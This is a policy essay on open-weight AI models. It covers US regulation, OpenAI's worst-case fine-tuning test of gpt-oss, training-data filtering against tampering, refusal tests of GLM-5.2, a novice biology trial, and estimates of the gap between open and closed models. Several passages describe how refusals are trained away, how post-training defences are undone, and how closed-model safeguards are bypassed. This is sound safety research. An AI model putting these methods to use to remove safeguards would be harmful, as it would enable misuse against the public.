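Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness without publishing weights. They expected some models to become too dangerous to publish soon, and suggested alternatives. A developer could let approved researchers examine and fine-tune a model through a controlled interface, pay outsiders to find flaws, or submit to independent audits. It could also release a model in stages and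 watch for misuse before each step. To spread power more widely, it could give the public a say in how the model behaves.

Just Security similarly recommends deciding model by model. Developers would assess each model under independent oversight, restrict the riskiest ones to approved researchers, and publish the rest.

These substitutes suit research and auditing best, provided the developer cannot refuse access to its critics. They do much less for privacy and independence. A hospital that must keep its records on site gains nothing from a researcher's access to a model on someone else's servers, and a start-up still depends on its supplier. If approved users receive the weights themselves, the weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

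### What NTIA recommended

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it thought the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. A ban would also have prevented much of the research that could supply better evidence, and it would have done little about models from other countries unless the government blocked foreign websites to stop Americans from downloading them.

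Under the agency's plan, the government would collect evidence and compare it with thresholds set for particular dangers. If a model crossed a threshold, the government would restrict it or take other measures. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the staff or expertise to do this.

The agency also recognised that researchers mostly study models after their release, so there might be no proof that a model was too dangerous to publish until anyone could download it. It proposed testing the best closed models, since open models would probably have similar abilities within months or years. Officials would also track how far open models lagged behind closed ones.

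This gives the government a warning period equal to the lag. If open models take nine months to catch up, officials have nine months to test a dangerous ability, agree on a response and defend it in court. If a developer publishes a model that is itself the most capable in the world, officials have no warning unless they tested it before release. NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models should undergo such tests.

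### Control number 4E091

In the Biden administration's last full week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with chips, and it capped imports of the most advanced ones by buyers in most countries. It also created the first American export control on model weights, classification number 4E091, which covered the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations.

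The bureau wanted a measure of how capable a model is, and chose the amount of computing used to train it as a rough substitute. For each fragment of a word in the training text, a computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of fragments. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which it published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments:

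$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is a little over a third of the threshold. The bureau said that a lower threshold would have been ineffective because similar models were already available from foreign suppliers. It therefore took account of foreign availability, which President Clinton had told officials in 1996 to disregard for encryption.

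A company needed a licence to store controlled weights abroad, and officials would normally refuse one for most countries. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories were exempt in most places if they met security conditions. The rule also covered some models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. It did not restrict access through an app or programming interface, or access by foreign employees of companies based in the United States or the allied countries. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did restrict such employees.

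The bureau also tried to stop companies from avoiding the threshold through distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used data generated by a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model to its own model's total.

None of this applied to published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it did not normally require licences for published technology and knew of no open model above the threshold. It considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had more computing power and better methods that they kept secret. It also thought the benefits of open weights exceeded the risks "for now". Its examples of benefits included AI safety research by small groups and translation software made by small companies. It cited the NTIA report and promised to keep watching for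 greater risks.

People could also fine-tune a published model without bringing it under the rule. The limit on extra training was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or, if higher, a quarter of a figure based on the best published model. (The bureau's introduction gives 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has the larger number.) Even the fixed limit was about two-thirds of the computing Meta had used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so almost any fine-tuning would have stayed within it.

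The best published model also determined which closed models needed a licence. The bureau exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold for closed models would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards".

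This wrote the idea of marginal risk into law, including the moving baseline that critics complain about. In its explanation, the bureau refers to closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one, but the regulation measures power by the number of training operations. A company with better secret methods could use fewer operations to train a closed model that was more capable than the best open one, and would need no licence for it.

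The regulation could also keep controls on closed models that performed worse than an open one, because it based its count on the most efficient published methods. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3 along with its methods. V3 nearly matched leading closed models on many tests after only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. On a literal reading, matching V3 took so few operations that its release would not have freed any closed model above 10^26, even one that performed worse.

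### Was the exemption a paradox?

Under the rule, an American company with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company, even one with a well-guarded data centre. But it could have posted the same weights on the internet without a licence, and anyone in Brazil or China could then have downloaded them.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The licence was meant to stop thieves and hostile governments from getting weights that their owner was keeping secret, and a public model has no secret weights to protect. A company was also unlikely to give away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid the licence requirement. And in January 2025 no known open model had crossed the threshold, so the exemption did not free any model that the rule would otherwise have controlled.

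The criticism is much stronger when applied to future models. The bureau justified the exemption on the grounds that existing open models were weak, but did not limit it to weak models. If a company had published a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations the following week, the exemption would have covered that too. Officials could have changed the rule afterwards, but they could not have recovered the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule did not even require notice, whereas the encryption rule of 2000 required people to tell the government when they published code.

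Biden's executive order had partly filled this gap by requiring developers to report training runs above the same threshold, along with the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect.

Requiring export licences for open weights would have come close to banning their publication, and Just Security adds that it would have done little to stop misuse by Americans. The article also suggests a political reason for the exemption. In 2024 supporters of open models had fiercely opposed a California safety bill that covered those models, and the governor had vetoed it. Exempting only weaker models and requiring tests before the release of stronger ones would have fit the bureau's reasoning better, but it would have faced the same opposition and probably a First Amendment lawsuit.

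### Withdrawal and the AI Action Plan

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The licence requirement for weights therefore never operated, and nobody learned whether it would have kept closed models from the people it was meant to exclude. The administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted the many countries whose access to chips it limited. The decision to rescind is little evidence of whether the exemption for open weights was sensible.

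The new administration went further than NTIA in supporting openness. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, encouraged open weights for several of the same reasons, including academic research, independence for start-ups and control over sensitive data. It put more emphasis than NTIA had on competition with China, arguing that open models could become global standards and that the United States should therefore have leading ones. The plan also proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to buy computing time, and having NTIA help small businesses adopt open models.

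It let each developer decide whether to publish and set no level of danger above which that would change. But it told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, which kept part of NTIA's plan for monitoring.

### Do open weights deter investment?

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Dean Ball made an economic argument against open weights. Ball had helped write the Action Plan, and had since left the White House and become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. He wrote that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips (post reproduced in onusoz, 2026). He thought the added danger from a model like K3 was too small for most people to notice, but expected that to change as models improved.

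He also predicted that if free models took over the market, governments would end up paying for AI as a public service. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him calling this "full AI communism". He said that while he was in government, supporters of open models had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models at public expense and give them away.

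NTIA had briefly raised the investment problem in 2024, noting that relying on open models might discourage expensive research. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models himself, explains in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* how this could happen. Free models force closed developers to charge less, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect these companies to be worth less, so they invest less.

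The size of the effect depends on the lag. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model and earns $150 million a month from it, after running costs, until a free model is as good. With a nine-month lag, the company earns $1.35 billion and makes a profit of $350 million, but with a four-month lag it earns $600 million and loses $400 million. Lambert estimated that K3 had shortened the lag from between six and nine months to between three and five.

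The example exaggerates the loss, because customers don't all leave on the day a free equivalent appears. Many businesses will pay for convenience and support, as they did with encryption in the 1990s. Running free weights also requires expensive computers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Moonshot could keep selling access to K3 after other companies began hosting it. Before it published the weights, Moonshot had more demand than it could handle and stopped accepting new subscribers within days, but this doesn't show how much income a company keeps after publication.

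Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects Ball's argument more completely. Stout says that when a product becomes cheap and widely available, investment moves elsewhere. Linux, a free operating system, copied much of what companies were selling, yet Android and much of the cloud-computing industry grew on top of it. Stout also thinks Ball faces a dilemma. If customers still value the most capable models, they will keep paying for them, and if they don't, the extra ability was not worth the price.

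Linux is good evidence that free software doesn't require state ownership, which makes it a good answer to the prediction about communism. It is weaker evidence about investment in frontier models. Thousands of programmers could improve Linux a little at a time, many of them paid by companies that profited from it in other ways, but a developer has to pay for most of a large training run before it has anything to sell. Stout's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that customers value a new model highly but don't pay for it long enough to cover its cost. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing might fund open models to increase demand for their other products, but they would not necessarily spend as much as closed developers do now.

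Lambert accepts that open weights slow investment but thinks this is good for society, because slower progress gives people more time to deal with new dangers and cheaper models reduce the power of a few companies. He doubts the effect is large enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies. So Ball's economic argument counts against open weights mainly for people who want frontier AI to advance as fast as possible.

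Lambert also thinks the most capable models should be available only in closed form for several months before open models match them, so that people have time to prepare defences. A closed developer has to earn back the cost of training during those same months.

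## OpenAI's test of its own open model, 2025

The White House's plan of July 2025 left each developer to decide whether a model was safe to publish. OpenAI made that decision the following month for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers made the most dangerous version of the model they could and tested it before the release. Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is relevant only to people who use the model unmodified. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy to remove the refusals, and OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the result could be.

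### The worst version OpenAI could make

The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could alter gpt-oss but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has roughly 120 billion weights. They first trained its refusal rate down to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser, and another at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions. They did not test whether the model could speed up AI research, a risk OpenAI also tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level.

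OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, and with three Chinese models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below the "High" capability level in its internal rules, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. An altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 was presumably below that level too. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards.

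The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was a single point ahead. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It answered some written questions better than human experts but was worse than they were at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

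The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a series of steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from mundane problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and more hacking practice did not fix them.

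OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and it published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had a reported test of this kind before release.

Still, the company that wanted to publish the model also designed the test and judged the result. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have found the worst case, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Another flaw probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the researchers fine-tuned it for harm but did not do the same to the Chinese models they compared it with.

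### How the baseline moves

OpenAI put more emphasis than in its earlier releases on what gpt-oss would add to existing technology, because OpenAI could do so little about the model once the weights were out. The verdict therefore depended on when gpt-oss was released. The versions of the three Chinese models that OpenAI tested had all come out in the ten weeks or so before gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished gpt-oss at the start of 2025, the same scores would have looked like a bigger advance, although the model would have been just as dangerous.

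Once published, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer's assessment of marginal risk, so small increases can add up across releases. Imprecise tests make these increases harder to detect, and some of OpenAI's results have margins of error several points wide. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last, but the tests cannot reliably detect a difference of less than five. Every developer can honestly report no clear advance, yet after five releases the best open model scores 15 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to consider a model's absolute level as well, so that open models do not gradually pass "High" unnoticed.

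The comparison with o3 was that kind of absolute check, and in August 2025 it gave the same result as the comparison with open models. The two results will not always match. OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution. If somebody publishes an open model at that level, the next developer's model may be too dangerous by the absolute standard but add nothing to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues give no rule for that case. They expect even small open models may eventually reach "High", and think developers will then need ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

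### Filtering the training data

OpenAI's experiment showed that refusal training cannot do this. Researchers have designed stronger defences to add after the main training, and often report that these withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers attack the defences, even the best have lasted only several hundred steps, each a slight adjustment to the weights after a small batch of examples. This is probably because the defences suppress the dangerous knowledge but leave much of it in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it back.

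An alternative is to keep the model from learning the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this approach. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion word fragments. The models differed mainly in how their training data was filtered. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, they used a small second model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for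 training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that models could guess. They also used a harder format in which the model cannot compare the answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

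The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million fragments of relevant text, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid one of those later defences but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

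Even a tenfold increase may leave the attack inexpensive. The longest one took 17 hours on two chips, which someone could rent for perhaps a hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and suggest that good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The collection of texts and questions they used had cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That could stop a lone attacker of the sort Hinton fears, but would be unlikely to stop a government.

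Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it reads later. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers gave them a relevant passage. Adding another defence helped, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. A user who can find the right documents could also read them without a model, so the model may add less in that case. The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and it tested factual knowledge, not the ability to help with real work. Filtering also seems to work better for specialised facts than for general behaviour, such as a willingness to produce abuse. It is unclear how well it could work for hacking, because programmers need much of the dangerous knowledge to secure their own software.

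OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biology collections in the training data, but gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. This does not contradict the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove everything relevant, because a model can still learn a fact from the half that remains.

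Later work has made filtering look better in some ways and worse in others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls it the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. According to the same paper, a developer could restore the missing knowledge at reasonable cost, while an adversary would still find this expensive. A company could then give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, although this works only if the complete model stays closed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models. The largest model they tested had 1.8 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Developers of models trained on genetic and protein data have also filtered out many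 viruses, but they relied on this without knowing how well it resists tampering in such models.

In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported in *DETER* that suppressing a subject during training, as well as filtering it out, made the knowledge much harder to restore. An attacker needed over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. They tested a model with only a billion weights and used ordinary medical research as a stand-in for dangerous material. But a month earlier, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) had retested O'Brien's models and argued that much of filtering's apparent resistance may disappear when an attacker prepares well. If they are right, the 20-fold figure needs retesting against a well-prepared attacker before anyone relies on it.

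### The British list of unsolved problems

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, calls worst-case testing like OpenAI's a crucial step before release. It counts the choice of training data among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, along with audits in which outsiders get full access to the model and can alter it as an attacker would.

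Its researchers also helped write *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which sets out 16 unsolved problems in five groups. Casper and O'Brien, who led the filtering study, are the paper's first two authors, which may partly explain why it covers training data.

| Stage | Examples of what researchers do not know |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text, and whether filters work across languages and in much larger models |
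| Training | How to make a model resist fine-tuning without making it worse at other things, or stop it from using dangerous information that it looks up |
| Testing | Which attacks a developer should try, since a defence that stops one may fail against another |
| Releasing in stages | Whether a developer can keep part of a model on its own servers without causing long delays or letting attackers reconstruct the missing part |
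| Tracking | How to tell which published model an altered copy came from |

The list comes with an admission that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make this expensive, and researchers do not yet know whether developers can make it expensive enough to matter.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

Some developers' models do not yet reliably refuse harmful requests. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

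CAISI, the American testing centre, found more mixed results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw with no stated bad intent. So a refusal rate of zero depends partly on how the tester words the task. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results may not match what Z.ai's own service would block.

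These rates hardly matter for a determined attacker. gpt-oss refused many requests until OpenAI's researchers trained it not to, and CAISI treats its own figures as a lower bound on misuse because attackers can do the same. Refusals may stop a casual user who would not retrain the model, though that user could look for a copy someone else has altered. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of models from Google and xAI. Those companies, however, can fix the faults for every user.

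Refusals also hinder defenders, which is why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its break-in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the next version also lacked meaningful safeguards.

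### 153 novices in a laboratory

A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to someone doing laboratory work. James Frank made a similar point about bomb blueprints in the 1960s. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work.

In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology requests, so in that respect they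 resembled open-weight models. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that is also used in gene therapy.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. AI came closest to making a clear difference in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They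 chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

Participants did not find the models especially useful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences. In the cell-growing task, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

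The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in two months, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about a third of the time, even though a doubling would matter a great deal for pandemic risk.

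The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some tasks. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some scientific training, or more skill at getting good answers from a model. The participants had only four hours of instruction in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

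They also expect the answer to change as models improve and people get better at using them, and they mention newer biology tools that make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Newer open models are already more capable than the ones in the trial. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025, nearly four months after the trial's last session. Higher test scores do not prove that these models would help a novice more, and specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated the older ones, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Finding out would take another trial, and this one's results appeared six months after it ended.

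## How far open models trail closed ones

By most estimates made in 2026, the best open-weight models were three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another. NTIA wanted officials to use this lag as a warning period, and Ball's worry about investment also depends on how long the lag is.

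### Measuring by dates, points and tasks

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare release dates. Researchers take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. This measures how long open developers took to match an older closed model, and they may take more or less time to match the current best one.

Researchers can also compare the best open and closed models available on the same day and report the difference in points. A single test works poorly for this because good models eventually answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores bunch near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

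CAISI builds its combined score with a technique that psychologists developed for school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to that open-weight model, 999 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

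The lag can also be measured for one kind of work, using the length of the tasks that models can complete. The nonprofit METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. From METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

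### Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model to score at least that much was apparently Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By that measure, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

The estimated lag is sensitive to small changes in the score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have been ahead of it, and the lag would have been more than eight months.

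The best closed model available to the public on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points. The lag in months hardly changed, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the model that Kimi K2.6 had caught up with.

Both figures are much less precise than they look. Epoch AI's plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model would be over eight months behind, and at the top it would be ahead of every closed model then on public sale. GPT-5.4 Pro's range, 155.1 to 165.4, overlaps with Kimi K2.6's.

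Comparing the ends of the two ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, though. The same test results determine the whole scale, so an error that raises one model's score often raises the other's as well. To account for this, Epoch AI draws many random samples from its test results, recalculates every model's score for each sample, and compares the two models within each recalculation.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the frontier was no better than that model. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations of their scores. If it had required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been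 six months.

The widely quoted four-month figure comes from a rule that resolves uncertainty in favor of open models. The average gap over the same period was eight points, with a plausible range of seven to eleven. Epoch AI separately found that the frontier had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

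### The estimates since 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months, or about seven points on the index it used. That average covers the whole period since January 2023, including the time when the earlier estimate was a year, so much of the apparent narrowing came from a new way of measuring. An estimate for early 2026, using the same index, put the lag at four months, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly.

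Some other general estimates are lower and some are higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a programmer who posts as yaroslavvb (2026), matched dates on a different combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the lag was almost ten months in December 2024 and 3.4 months in June 2026, when the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies a lag of six months.

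For each of 17 tests, analysts in a 2026 comparison noted when the first closed model and the first open model passed a given score, such as 40 per cent. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

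### Hacking skills

The lag in hacking ability matters most for security. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first public analysis of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

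The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually needed more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

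A second test was closer to a real attack. Each model started with access to one part of a simulated company network and had to complete 32 steps to take it over, a task the institute estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, the leading open model, better than V4 Pro.

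The institute puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them and cannot always tell why a model got stuck. A model might lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it might lose track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the model.

CAISI used different tests and got a similar result for GLM-5.2, finding its hacking skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. Epoch AI's first such index used about fifteen tests, which mostly measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The British institute's short tasks covered more kinds of skill, so the longer lag in October does not prove that open models had fallen further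 behind since July.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek published in April 2026, is useful for comparing the methods because several testers measured it.

| Tests | Closed model with a similar result | Lag of V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection, according to CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
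| Short hacking tasks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, from AISI | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| Nine tests in five subjects, from CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Developers can train models for public tests deliberately, or by accident when the questions spread online and end up in the training data. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one public mathematics test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 92. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain the low scores.

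Another possible reason, besides training for the tests, is that many of the public tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, whereas the unpublished programming test still separates them. Open models may also be weaker at long practical jobs than at exam questions. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It scored 93 per cent on a mathematics test, slightly better than GPT-5, but solved only 40 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, while GPT-5 solved over 73 per cent. A lag calculated from the mathematics test would have been three months at most.

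Epoch AI thinks open developers probably tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Support for this comes from tests that few developers are likely to have prepared for. In one, included in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of findings, models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

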